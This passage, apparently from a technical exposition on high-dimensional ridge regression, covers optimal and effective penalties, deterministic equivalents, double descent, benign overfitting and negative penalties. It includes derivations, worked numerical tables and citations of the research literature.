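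Ridge penalizes this length. With a positive penalty, the fit leaves a noisy response partly unexplained when matching it would take very large coefficients. The best penalty removes the peak entirely, but a small one flattens only its centre, roughly where |1 − g| is below 2√L. A raw penalty of 1 in the table above therefore changes little outside the range from about 460 to 550 samples.

For Gaussian features with unit variance, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds at every n and p and for every coefficient vector: at the best penalty, one more sample never raises the expected error. The proof is short. Let t_1, ..., t_p be the eigenvalues of X'X. At the raw penalty p s2/r2, the excess error is the expected value of

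s2 × sum of 1/(t_j + p s2/r2)

Adding a row to X cannot lower any eigenvalue of X'X, so no term in the sum can rise. The proof also covers any fixed raw penalty above the best one. It fails for smaller penalties because an eigenvalue that rises from zero can add more variance than the bias it removes, as happens in the table at a raw penalty of 1.

In Liao and Mahoney's simulations, the error on independent test sets of 2,048 samples peaks sharply at n = p with L = 0.00001, and the peak is much lower with L = 0.1. For s2 = r2 = 1, the formula gives an excess error at p = n of about 158 for the first penalty and 1.3 for the second. Even the second penalty leaves a small bump, since the error falls to 1.23 at p = 2n. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) distinguishes the smallest achievable error, which rises steadily with p/n, from the error at a fixed penalty,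 which need not.

Extra features can bring extra signal, which affects whether a larger model helps. Nakkiran and colleagues fit the model to a random projection of the full feature vector. With the best penalty, increasing the size of the projection never makes the model worse. In the example of Hastie and colleagues in the previous section, the best excess error rises again beyond about p = n. The results differ because each added dimension of a random projection brings the same share of the signal on average, while later features in the Hastie example bring less and less.

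The guarantee about extra samples does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case, with non-Gaussian features and noise whose variance depends on the features, where the best ridge predictor gets worse with more samples. They conjecture that this does not happen with correlated Gaussian features, and support the conjecture with numerical checks. An error curve can also have more than one peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) cites a derivation for ridge regression in which the features vary on several well-separated scales and the signal is aligned with them. The error then peaks once for each scale, as the data become sufficient to resolve it.

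### Few features per sample does not mean a small penalty

As p/n goes to zero, the eigenvalues of S all approach 1, and the excess error at a fixed L approaches r2 L^2/(1 + L)^2, the same bias that remains when p is fixed. The table shows the excess error for s2 = r2 = 1.

| p/n | L = 1 | L = 0.1 | L = p/n (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.296 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 0.293 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.254 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
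| 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| limit 0 | 0.250 | 0.008 | 0 |

No single value of L works well across the whole table. L = 1 is best at p = n, but at 1,000 samples per feature it gives 250 times the smallest error. Dicker proves that with the best penalty, the excess error behaves like g s2 r2/(g s2 + r2) for small g, so it goes to zero as g does. The best penalty also goes to zero, in proportion to g, so a user who retunes the penalty for each sample size doesn't run into this problem.

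So for fixed coefficients, the excess error vanishes only if both p/n and L go to zero. Popa and colleagues treat the two limits separately. With a fixed number of features, they let the penalty go to zero, and the ridge coefficients converge to those of the best linear predictor. When the number of features grows in proportion to the sample size, they keep the penalty fixed, and a shrinkage bias remains in their error formula.

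When p is fixed and n grows, a fixed raw penalty c is harmless because L = c/n goes to zero. The theorem of Sarkar and colleagues relies on this, with a fixed raw penalty and p = o(n). Increasing the raw penalty in proportion to n is a mistake here unless the signal weakens as n grows.

### A penalty proportional to n without high dimension

*A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator*, dated August 2026, studies exactly that exception. The number of features is fixed, the raw penalty grows in proportion to n, and the coefficients lie within a distance of order 1/√n of a reference vector b0 towards which ridge shrinks. Ordinary ridge has b0 = 0. The ridge coefficients are then approximately Gaussian, with

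mean error = −L (C + L I)^-1 (b − b0)

covariance = (1/n) (C + L I)^-1 V (C + L I)^-1

where V is the large-sample covariance matrix of X'e/√n. Leaving V general allows the noise variance to differ between samples and the samples to be correlated over time, which the high-dimensional theorems above exclude. The paper also proves that if L goes to zero, ridge has the same limiting distribution as least squares. In this setting, then, a raw penalty has a lasting effect only if it grows as fast as n.

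For uncorrelated features with unit variance, constant noise variance and b0 = 0, the paper's formula for the excess error is the classical one, (L^2 r2 + s2 p/n)/(1 + L)^2. But now r2 = h/n, with h constant, so the bias and the variance are both of order 1/n. The best raw penalty, p s2/r2, becomes n p s2/h, which grows in proportion to n because the signal weakens. In the proportional regime it also grows with n, but because p increases.

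In the first simulation of *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator*, p = 10, h = 10 and s2 = 1, so the best L is 1. At that value, the formula gives an excess error of 5/n, half that of least squares. The formula closely follows the simulated error for L between 0.001 and 5 at sample sizes of 500, 1,000 and 3,000. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the penalty that best predicts each sample from the others, has an excess error about 20% higher than the paper's rule. But the comparison favours that rule because it used the true value of h. In practice, h is unknown and can't be estimated precisely from the data, however many samples there are.

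The weak-signal assumption is essential. If b stays at a fixed distance from b0 while the raw penalty grows in proportion to n, the bias, measured in units of 1/√n, grows without bound, and the excess error levels off at r2 L^2/(1 + L)^2. High dimension also limits the approximation. With 300 correlated features and 500 samples, it follows the simulated error less closely than with 50 features, especially for penalties far from the best one. Cross-validation also does slightly better than the paper's rule in the 300-feature case.

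## Correlated features: replacing the random data by fixed quantities

With uncorrelated features, the eigenvectors of S point in random directions, so the error depends only on the eigenvalues of S. When features are correlated, the samples spread further along some directions than others, and the eigenvectors of S partly line up with those of C. The bias, L^2 b'(S + L I)^-1 C (S + L I)^-1 b, then depends on that alignment and on the direction of b, as well as on the eigenvalues of S. Theorists handle this by replacing the random matrix Q = (S + L I)^-1 with a fixed matrix built from C.

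### What a deterministic equivalent is

No fixed matrix can match Q in every respect, because S stays away from C in its worst direction at any sample size. A weaker kind of match is enough. In the definition that Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, use, a fixed matrix B is a deterministic equivalent of a random matrix A if

tr[T (A − B)] → 0

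for every fixed matrix T in some suitable class. Each T asks for one number computed from A. With T = I/p, that number is the average of the diagonal entries. With T = bb', it is b'Ab, the kind of number that appears in the bias.

With n = p, uncorrelated features and L = 1, the eigenvalues of Q are spread between 0.2 and 1 at any sample size, so Q isn't close to a multiple of the identity. Its deterministic equivalent is still 0.618 I, because b'Qb is close to 0.618 r2 for any b chosen before seeing the data. The equivalence requires T to be fixed. If T is built from the top eigenvector of S, which depends on the data, the value is about 0.2 instead of 0.618.

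### Removing one sample

The argument that finds the equivalent extends the one for uncorrelated features. Suppose that each feature vector has the form x_i = C^(1/2) z_i, where the entries of z_i are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Let Q_i be the matrix Q computed without sample i, still dividing by n. Since Q is the inverse of S + L I,

L Q + (1/n) × sum of Q x_i x_i' = I

The Sherman–Morrison formula relates Q to Q_i:

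Q x_i = Q_i x_i / (1 + x_i'Q_i x_i/n)

As in the uncorrelated case, the number x_i'Q_i x_i/n is close to its average, which is now tr(C Q_i)/n. Removing one sample hardly changes this trace, so all n samples have nearly the same value. Call it a. The sum above then becomes

(1/n) × sum of Q x_i x_i' ≈ (1/(1 + a)) × (1/n) × sum of Q_i x_i x_i' ≈ Q C/(1 + a)

where the last step replaces x_i x_i' by its average, C. Putting this back gives Q (C/(1 + a) + L I) ≈ I, and therefore

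Q ≈ (C/(1 + a) + L I)^-1

Write L* = L(1 + a). Multiplying both sides by L turns the result into

L (S + L I)^-1 ≈ L* (C + L* I)^-1

So the random inverse behaves like an inverse built from the true covariance with a larger penalty L*, called the effective penalty. Liu and Dobriban (2019), in *Ridge Regression*, state the result in the other form, with the penalty unchanged and C multiplied by 1/(1 + a). This factor arises because every sample is part of the matrix being inverted. Adding x_i to S makes S larger along x_i, so the inverse becomes smaller in the direction that matters for sample i.

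Both approximations in the argument can fail. One is that x_i'Q_i x_i is close to its average, which isn't true if, for example, all the features of a sample share one random scale factor. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) assumes that large deviations from the average are exponentially rare. The entries of z_i don't have to be independent, and *Quantitative deterministic equivalent of sample covariance matrices with a general dependence structure* (2022) makes the leave-one-out argument for features with more general dependence.

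The averaging over samples is more delicate. Stark and Dörnemann give a counterexample to a lemma that Rubio and Mestre published in 2011 and many later papers relied on. According to the lemma, if the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the average of x_i'A_i x_i − tr(A_i) over the samples goes to zero when each A_i is computed from the other samples only and is not too large. The counterexample has two features that take the values 1 and −1. Both off-diagonal entries of A_i are half the product of all the other samples' features, and the diagonal is zero. Then x_i'A_i x_i is the product of all feature values in the data set, which is the same for every i, so the average is 1 or −1 however large n is.

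The matrices Q_i don't behave like this, because removing a further sample changes them only slightly. Stark and Dörnemann use this to prove the equivalence for ridge without the faulty lemma, assuming only bounded fourth moments for the entries of z_i. Hastie and colleagues, and Liu and Dobriban, had both used a theorem of Rubio and Mestre that depends on the lemma. The counterexample doesn't make their results false, and the new proof fills the gap for ridge.

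### The equation for the effective penalty

The number a is itself a trace of Q, so the equivalence can be used a second time to find it. Since a ≈ tr(CQ)/n, and L* − L = La,

L* − L = (L*/n) tr[C (C + L* I)^-1]

Dividing by L* and multiplying by n gives the equation in the form that Cheng and Montanari use:

n (1 − L/L*) = tr[C (C + L* I)^-1]

The equation contains no random quantities. If c_j are the eigenvalues of C, the right side is the sum of c_j/(c_j + L*). As L* grows, the right side falls and, for any positive L, the left side rises, so there is exactly one solution, which a computer can find quickly by bisection.

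The ratio c_j/(c_j + L*) is the share of the signal coefficient that the fit keeps, on average, along the j-th eigenvector of C. A direction with variance far above L* counts as almost 1 and a direction with variance far below it as almost 0. The sum, written D from here on, is the effective degrees of freedom. It is also close to tr[S(S + L I)^-1], the same count made on the actual training data. The equation therefore amounts to

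L* = L / (1 − D/n)

If the fit uses half as many degrees of freedom as there are samples, the effective penalty L* is twice the nominal penalty L. The difference L* − L is at most tr(C)/n, the total variance of the features divided by the number of samples. When n is much larger than tr(C)/L, the two penalties are nearly equal and the classical theory applies.

As L goes to zero, L* also goes to zero if p is less than n, because D is then below n for every positive L*. If p is greater than n, D falls from p towards zero as L* rises, so it equals n at some positive L*, which is the limit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the same two cases. Ridgeless regression with more features than samples therefore still acts as a penalised fit in terms of the true covariance, with a penalty set by C and n.

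A user who doesn't know C can still approximate L* by n/tr[(XX'/n + L I)^-1], which involves only the training features.

### The variance and the bias

For the variance, (s2/n) tr[C S Q^2], the equivalence is almost enough by itself. The matrix S Q^2 is the derivative of LQ with respect to L. So the variance is s2/n times the derivative of tr[C L Q], which is close to L* D. Let D2 be the sum of the squared shares,

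D2 = tr[C^2 (C + L* I)^-2]

The derivative of L* D with respect to L* is D2, and differentiating the equation for L* gives

dL*/dL = 1 / (1 − D2/n)

Multiplying the two leaves

variance ≈ s2 (D2/n) / (1 − D2/n)

The bias contains Q twice, with C in between, and replacing each LQ by L*(C + L* I)^-1 gives the wrong limit. For uncorrelated features with n = p and L = 1, it gives a bias of 0.382 r2 instead of the correct 0.447 r2. The two copies of Q come from the same training set, so their deviations from the equivalent don't average out in the product. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) uses a separate "second-order" equivalent for such products.

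One way to derive it, which Stark and Dörnemann credit to Louart, is to add a small multiple of C to the matrix before inverting. The derivative of (S + L I + tC)^-1 with respect to t, at t = 0, is −QCQ, which is the product in the bias. The leave-one-out argument works as before for the enlarged matrix and gives the equivalent ((1/(1 + a) + t) C + L I)^-1, where a now depends on t. Differentiating this, and allowing for the change in a, yields

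L^2 Q C Q ≈ L*^2 (C + L* I)^-1 C (C + L* I)^-1 / (1 − D2/n)

The denominator is the correction that plain substitution misses. Now let b_j be the component of b along the j-th eigenvector of C (no longer of S), and define the unlearned signal

U = sum of c_j b_j^2 × (L*/(c_j + L*))^2

Then the bias is U/(1 − D2/n). The three parts of the prediction error fit into one formula:

prediction error ≈ (s2 + U) / (1 − D2/n)

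The signal in direction j has variance c_j b_j^2, and the fit shrinks its coefficient by a fraction L*/(c_j + L*), so U is the signal variance left unexplained because of shrinkage. D2 measures how much noise enters the fit. It is at most D because it squares each share, and each share is at most 1. For example, a direction shrunk by half counts as 1/2 in D but 1/4 in D2.

The factor 1/(1 − D2/n) multiplies both the noise and the unlearned signal, because both act as a part of the response that the fit can't explain. An unexplained part of variance V causes errors in the coefficients, which add V D2/n to the prediction error. This added error is spread over all directions and acts as further noise when the fit estimates any one of them, which adds V (D2/n)^2, and so on. The series V + V D2/n + V (D2/n)^2 + ... adds up to V/(1 − D2/n). The factor is very large when D2 is close to n, which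 produces the peak of double descent.

### The equivalent problem with one observation per direction

Cheng and Montanari describe a much simpler regression that has the same error. In place of n random samples, there is a single observation u_j for each eigenvector of C:

u_j = √c_j b_j + noise with variance N/n

This is the sequence model of classical statistics. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian. Ridge regression with penalty L* minimises the sum of (u_j − √c_j w_j)^2 + L* w_j^2, and because the directions no longer interact, the solution is a separate shrinkage for each one:

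w_j = √c_j u_j / (c_j + L*)

Its expected excess error is U + N D2/n, where the term with D2 is the noise that gets through the shrinkage. The remaining choice is N. It is not s2. Cheng and Montanari set it equal to s2 plus the model's own excess error, so that

N = s2 + U + N D2/n

The solution, N = (s2 + U)/(1 − D2/n), is the prediction error of the original problem. The simple model therefore gives the right excess error when its penalty is L* instead of L and its noise variance is N instead of s2.

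Multiplying X'y/n by C^(-1/2) is not enough to prove this result, as Cheng and Montanari explain. The components of the resulting vector are √c_j b_j plus a term that looks like noise, as in the sequence model. But nothing guarantees that this term is equally strong in all directions, and the construction gives no reason why ridge on the original data should behave like ridge on the new vector. The noise level is also wrong, because it can't depend on the penalty as N does. For uncorrelated features it is s2 + r2, the full variance of the responses. With n = p and s2 = r2 = L = 1, that is 2, whereas N is 1.618.

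### Other notation, and the uncorrelated case

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove the formula for kernel ridge regression, which is ridge on a very long or infinite list of features that a kernel function defines implicitly. They sum the squared loss, so their penalty is the raw penalty nL, and their equation reads

n − (raw penalty)/L* = tr[C (C + L* I)^-1]

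This is the equation above with nL written as one symbol. The effective penalty is the same number in both conventions. Misiakiewicz and Saeed also use √c_j b_j as the j-th coefficient, so U appears in their formula without the factor c_j.

For uncorrelated features with unit variance, every c_j is 1 and the equation for L* becomes

1 − L/L* = g/(1 + L*)

The bias and variance formulas reduce to

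bias = r2 L*^2 / ((1 + L*)^2 − g)

variance = s2 g / ((1 + L*)^2 − g)

At g = 1 and L = 1, the effective penalty L* is 1.618. The variance is then 0.171 s2 and the bias 0.447 r2, which match the exact calculation from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The average coefficient keeps 1/(1 + L*) = 38% of its size, whereas the classical factor 1/(1 + L) would give 50%. Without a penalty, L* = g − 1 when g is above 1, which recovers the ridgeless limits. When g is below 1, still without a penalty, L* = 0 and D2 = p for any covariance matrix without zero eigenvalues, so least squares has the same limiting error for all such matrices.

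### A worked example with strong and weak directions

Suppose there are 1,000 samples and 10,100 feature directions, of which 100 have variance 1 and 10,000 have variance 0.01. The two groups have the same total variance, 100 each. With no penalty, the equation for L* is

1,000 = 100/(1 + L*) + 100/(0.01 + L*)

and its solution is L* = 0.1. The strong directions use 91 degrees of freedom and the weak ones 909. The fit keeps 91% of a strong coefficient on average but only 9% of a weak one. Squaring the shares gives D2 = 82.6 + 82.6 = 165.3, so the inflating factor is 1/(1 − 0.165) = 1.198 and the variance is 0.198 s2.

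The value 0.1 comes from the 10,000 weak directions. Over these directions, the weak parts of two different samples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 100. They therefore affect the strong directions much as a raw penalty of 100 would, which corresponds to L = 0.1. Hastie and colleagues describe the same effect in a model where every feature contains independent noise, which acts as an extra ridge term. But in this example the weak directions also contribute half of the variance, which an explicit penalty would not do.

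The bias of ridgeless regression depends on where the signal lies. If it lies entirely in the strong directions, U = (0.1/1.1)^2 r2 = 0.0083 r2, and the inflating factor raises this to a bias of 0.0099 r2, about 1% of the variance r2 of the signal x'b.

If the signal lies entirely in the weak directions, the bias is again 0.0099 r2, but the signal's variance is now only 0.01 r2, so the bias is 99% of it. Shrinkage alone leaves 83% of the signal's variance unexplained, and the inflating factor accounts for the rest of the bias. Once the variance term is added, the predictor is worse than always predicting zero unless the signal is very strong compared with the noise.

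Now add a penalty, with s2 = r2 = 1 and the signal in the strong directions.

| L | L* | D, strong directions | D, weak directions | variance | bias | excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 91 | 909 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 0.208 |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 86 | 596 | 0.124 | 0.021 | 0.145 |
| 0.13 | 0.246 | 80 | 391 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.637 | 61 | 154 | 0.041 | 0.158 | 0.199 |
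| 1 | 1.153 | 46 | 86 | 0.023 | 0.293 | 0.316 |

A penalty of 0.13 is roughly optimal and cuts the excess error by 38%. It removes more than half of the degrees of freedom in the weak directions, which contain only noise, but only about an eighth of those in the strong directions. A penalty of 1 is too large because it shrinks the strong coefficients by more than half.

A penalty can't recover the signal in the weak directions. Take s2 = 1 and r2 = 100, so that the signal again has variance 1. Ridgeless regression has an excess error of 1.19, and even the best penalty leaves it above 0.999. The data contain too little information to estimate 10,000 separate small coefficients, so the best the user can do is predict almost zero.

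In this example, the penalty matters more when there are more samples. With 10,000 samples, close to the number of features, L* falls to 0.0001 when L = 0. D2 is then 9,901, the inflating factor is about 101 and the variance is 100 s2. With the signal in the strong directions and s2 = r2 = 1, this tenfold increase in samples raises the excess error from 0.208 to 100 if the penalty stays at zero, but lowers it from 0.129 to 0.025 if the penalty is tuned, which here means setting it to about 0.095.

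### When the signal is spread evenly

Dobriban and Wager's coefficients, drawn at random with variance r2/p each, have no preferred direction. The formulas then simplify a good deal, and they explain why the best penalty doesn't depend on C. Putting r2/p for b_j^2 makes U equal to (r2/p) L* (D − D2). Using the equation for L* to eliminate D leaves

prediction error ≈ r2 L*/g + (s2 − r2 L/g) / (1 − D2/n)

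The derivative of L* with respect to L is 1/(1 − D2/n), so two terms cancel when we differentiate this expression in L. This leaves (s2 − r2 L/g) times the derivative of the inflating factor. For any C, that factor falls as L grows, because a larger penalty lowers D2. The error therefore decreases until L = g s2/r2 and increases afterwards.

At the minimum the second term vanishes, and the prediction error is

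r2 L*/g = s2 L*/L

At the best penalty, the ratio of the effective to the nominal penalty therefore equals the ratio of the prediction error to the noise variance. For uncorrelated features with n = p and s2 = r2 = 1, both ratios are 1.618.

In the example with 1,000 samples, spreading a signal of variance 1 evenly over all 10,100 directions gives r2 = 50.5, with half of the variance coming from each group. With s2 = 1, the best penalty is 10.1/50.5 = 0.2, the effective penalty is 0.321 and the prediction error is 1.61. The excess error of 0.61 is a little more than the weak group's signal variance of 0.50, nearly all of which the fit misses. Without a penalty, the excess error is 0.70, of which 0.50 is bias. This bias matches the ridgeless formula of Hastie and colleagues for evenly spread coefficients, which gives r2 L*/g in the present notation.

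The example also shows how much a user loses by assuming an even spread when the signal is concentrated. For the same signal variance and noise, the best excess error is 0.13 if the signal lies in the strong directions, 0.61 if it is spread equally over all directions, and nearly 1 if it lies in the weak ones. When the signal is not spread evenly, the best penalty is no longer g s2/r2 and can be zero or negative.

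### Where the formulas came from

The equation for L* is much older than its use in regression. Marchenko and Pastur's theorem of 1967 already covered general covariance matrices. It describes the limiting eigenvalues of S through an equation for a Stieltjes transform, which Jack Silverstein put on a stronger footing in 1995. Let v be the average of 1/(d + L) over the n eigenvalues d of XX'/n. The limit of v solves

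1/v = L + (1/n) × sum of c_j / (1 + c_j v)

and writing L* for 1/v turns this into the equation for the effective penalty.

That theorem covers only eigenvalues, but prediction error also depends on traces in which C and Q appear together, such as tr(CQ). Ledoit and Péché found the limits of these traces in 2011, in work on how the eigenvectors of S relate to those of C. Dobriban and Wager used these limits to obtain the error of ridge with random coefficients and correlated features, shortly after Dicker worked out the uncorrelated Gaussian case. With s2 = 1, Dobriban and Wager's prediction error at the best penalty is 1/(L v), which is the ratio L*/L found above.

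An early version of the paper by Hastie and colleagues also assumed random coefficients. In 2020, Wu and Xu, and Richards and colleagues, extended the result to coefficients that line up with particular eigenvectors of C. Hastie and colleagues then proved a version for a fixed b at finite n and p. They wrote the bias and variance with Stieltjes transforms and their derivatives, which makes the effective penalty hard to see. For ridgeless regression, their constant c0 is 1/(g L*).

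Cheng and Montanari rewrote the formulas in terms of L* and proved them without requiring p to be comparable to n, so they also cover infinitely many features when the total variance tr(C) is finite. In the proofs, the gap between the formulas and the actual error depends on the sample size, the penalty and the distribution of the features.

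## When the error does go to zero, and when the best penalty is zero or negative

For some feature distributions, the bias and variance formulas give an excess error that goes to zero even when p is far larger than n. For others, they give the smallest error when the penalty is zero or negative.

### Benign overfitting

Sort the eigenvalues c_j of C from largest to smallest. Call a direction strong if its variance is at least the effective penalty L*, and weak otherwise, and let k be the number of strong directions. The effective number of weak directions is

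R = (sum of c_j)^2 / (sum of c_j^2)

with both sums over the weak directions. If m weak directions all have the same variance, R = m. If a few of them hold most of the variance, R is small.

The variance of the fit depends on D2/n. A strong direction adds at most 1 to D2, and a weak one adds at most (c_j/L*)^2. For any penalty of zero or more, the effective degrees of freedom D cannot exceed n. Each weak direction adds at least c_j/(2L*) to D, so L* is at least the total weak variance divided by 2n. Together these give

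D2/n ≤ k/n + 4n/R

The variance therefore goes to zero if k is much smaller than n and R is much larger. In other words, there must be few strong directions, followed by a long, flat tail of weak ones. For the bias, the same split gives

U ≤ L*^2 × (sum of b_j^2/c_j over strong directions) + (sum of c_j b_j^2 over weak directions)

This is small when the signal lies in directions whose variance is far above L*. Cheng and Montanari prove bounds of this form.

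None of this requires a positive penalty. Ridgeless regression can fit every noisy training response exactly and still have an excess error that goes to zero. Peter Bartlett and colleagues called this benign overfitting in 2019, and Tsigler and Bartlett extended the analysis in 2020. Their bounds hold up to unspecified constants, whereas Cheng and Montanari's formulas give the error itself.

As an example, suppose that ten directions have variance 1 and contain the whole signal, and that n^2/10 weak directions share a total variance of 10. With no penalty, the equation for the effective penalty has the exact solution L* = 10/n. For s2 = r2 = 1 the excess error is:

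| n | p | p/n | L* | excess error, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,010 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 100,010 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,010 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With uncorrelated features and p/n = 1,000, even the best penalty leaves an excess error of 0.999.

The weak directions absorb the training noise. The weak parts of different samples are nearly perpendicular, so the fit can match the noise in one response by adjusting the coefficients along that sample's weak part, with little effect on the fit to the other samples. The weak part of a new sample is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so the absorbed noise hardly changes its prediction. For the same reason, the predictor would miss almost all of a signal in the weak directions.

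### Eigenvalues that follow a power law

In the table, the feature distribution changes as n grows. Cheng and Montanari's Theorem 5 covers growing n with a fixed distribution and infinitely many features. In its main case, the eigenvalues are i^-a for i = 1, 2, 3, ..., with a above 1 so that their sum is finite, and the penalty is a constant times n^-a.

The limit follows from the general formulas. When L* is small, replacing the sum for D by an integral gives

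D ≈ K L*^(-1/a), where K = (π/a)/sin(π/a)

The same step for D2 gives (1 − 1/a) D. Since D/n = 1 − L/L*, the variance is

variance → s2 (a − 1)(1 − L/L*) / (1 + (a − 1) L/L*)

With a penalty of order n^-a, L* is also of order n^-a, so L/L* tends to a constant below 1 and the variance does not vanish. The bias vanishes roughly like n^-a if the coefficients decay fast enough. As the penalty goes to zero, so does L/L*, and the variance tends to (a − 1) s2. This is half the noise variance at a = 1.5 and twice the noise variance at a = 3, where the total prediction error is three times the noise variance, however many samples there are.

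Both conditions for benign overfitting fail here. The number of strong directions grows in proportion to n, and so does R, because the eigenvalues just below L* hold a fixed share of the weak variance. Theorem 5 also covers eigenvalues that fall in steps, staying constant over longer and longer blocks. The variance then depends on where n lies within a block, so it doesn't settle at one value as n grows, but it still does not vanish.

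Eigenvalues close to 1/i behave differently. Cheng and Montanari take 1/(i (1 + log i)^m) with m above 1, where the logarithm is needed to keep the total variance finite. The tail is now so heavy that L* is larger than the n-th eigenvalue by a factor of order log n, and only about n/log n directions are strong. For a penalty near zero, the variance is about

(m − 1) s2 / log n

The bias also goes to zero, so overfitting is benign, but the error falls slowly. Halving the variance requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand to a million.

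### A larger penalty makes the error vanish

The variance in the power-law case stays constant because the penalty shrinks as fast as n^-a. Suppose instead that L goes to zero more slowly, so that L n^a goes to infinity. L* is never below L, so

D/n ≤ K (L n^a)^(-1/a)

which goes to zero, and the variance goes to zero with it. L* is L/(1 − D/n), so it approaches L, which also goes to zero. Each direction's contribution to U then vanishes, and the contributions can never add up to more than the signal variance, so U vanishes too. Theorem 5 does not include such penalties, but Cheng and Montanari's general error bound covers the variance when L is only slightly larger than n^-a in order, and raising L further can only lower it.

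The table gives the excess error for a = 2 and s2 = 1, with a coefficient vector of length 1 along the strongest direction.

| n | L = 0 | L = 1/n^2 | L = 1/n | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.0025 | 0.0083 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.00025 | 0.0083 |

All four columns use the same features, signal and noise. With L = 0 or L = 1/n^2 the variance remains, with L = 0.1 the bias remains, and with L = 1/n both vanish. So for features like these, a persistent error comes from the penalty's scale and not from the dimension, which is infinite in all four columns.

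### Many weak features act as a penalty

In the benign examples, the weak directions keep L* above zero even when L is zero. This is implicit regularisation. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, give a short proof that it can match an explicit penalty exactly. Take any data set and add q columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance nL/q. Then fit ridgeless regression to the enlarged data. The fit depends on the features through the n-by-n matrix of inner products between samples, which is now

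XX' + (inner products of the random columns)

By the law of large numbers, the second term tends to nL I as q grows. The coefficients of the original features therefore tend to

X'(XX' + nL I)^-1 y

which equals the ridge solution with penalty L. On a new sample, the extra columns contribute almost nothing to the prediction. The random columns must be independent of each other, but they may depend on the original features or even on the response.

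If weak features already supply a penalty, the explicit one should be smaller. For p0 informative features that are uncorrelated and have unit variance, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit raw penalty as about p0 s2/r2 minus the raw penalty that the noise features supply. When the signal is strong, the first term is small and the best explicit penalty is negative.

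### What a negative penalty does

A negative L gives a usable predictor as long as L is greater than minus the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S. The factor d/(d + L) is then greater than 1, so the fit enlarges the ridgeless coefficients instead of shrinking them. With L = −0.03, the coefficient grows by 3% along a direction with eigenvalue 1 and by 43% along one with eigenvalue 0.1. Kim and Oh (2025) prove in *A Ridge Too Far* that the enlargement is always greatest along the directions with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues.

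In the limiting formulas, L can fall until D2 = n, where the inflating factor 1/(1 − D2/n) becomes infinite. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* uses this limit as the lower end of its search for the best penalty. For uncorrelated features, the penalty at this limit is −(√g − 1)^2, minus the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

The previous section's two-level example has 1,000 samples, 100 directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.01. With the signal in the strong directions and r2 = s2 = 1, the best penalty was about 0.13. The table raises r2 to 100 and keeps everything else the same.

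| L | L* | bias | variance | excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.246 | 4.24 | 0.09 | 4.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 2.08 | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| −0.03 | 0.062 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| −0.04 | 0.047 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

At L = 0, the weak directions shrink the strong coefficients by 9%, and with a signal this large the bias from that shrinkage outweighs the variance. A penalty of −0.03 reduces the shrinkage to 6%, which halves the bias, doubles the variance, and lowers the excess error by 27%. The best penalty is not far from the lower limit, near −0.049, where the error becomes infinite.

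The subtraction rule predicts −0.099 here, which is beyond that limit. It assumes there are so many noise features that they add no variance of their own, and 10,000 is too few. For the same reason, the best penalty changes sign at r2 of about 15 s2, whereas the rule predicts r2 = s2.

### The evidence from real data

Kobak and colleagues came to the subject through a liver toxicity data set of 64 rats, in which the expression levels of 3,116 genes were used to predict ten clinical chemistry measurements. They standardised all the variables and ran tenfold cross-validation separately for each measurement. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty and rose steeply at smaller penalties. The curves looked similar with 75 genes. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others,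 the minimum was at a larger penalty, but the error at penalties near zero was almost as low.

Cross-validation on 64 animals is noisy, and the paper tests only positive penalties on these data, so the experiment shows that a penalty can be useless but not that a negative one is better. The paper reports the same pattern in several other genomics data sets.

To test negative penalties, they simulated 64 samples with features that all had variance 1.1 and covariance 0.1 with each other. All the coefficients were equal, and the signal variance was ten times the noise variance. The covariance matrix has one strong direction, in which all features rise and fall together, and the coefficient vector points exactly along it. The best penalty was positive with 50, 75 or 150 features and negative from about 600 features on. At 1,000 features, the best raw penalty was −150, or L = −2.3.

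The limiting formulas give almost the same best penalty. It reduces the excess error by only about 5%, from 0.257 s2 with no penalty to 0.243 s2. Ridgeless regression is nearly as good as tuned ridge in this simulation, even though there are 16 times as many features as samples.

Kobak and colleagues also tested their theorem in the simulation with 50 features, where the best raw penalty was 31. When they added random columns with a total variance of 31 and used no penalty, about 200 columns brought the error very close to that of tuned ridge. When they gave each random column variance 1, the error was lowest at a certain number of columns. With more columns than that, the fit shrank too much and the best explicit penalty became negative.

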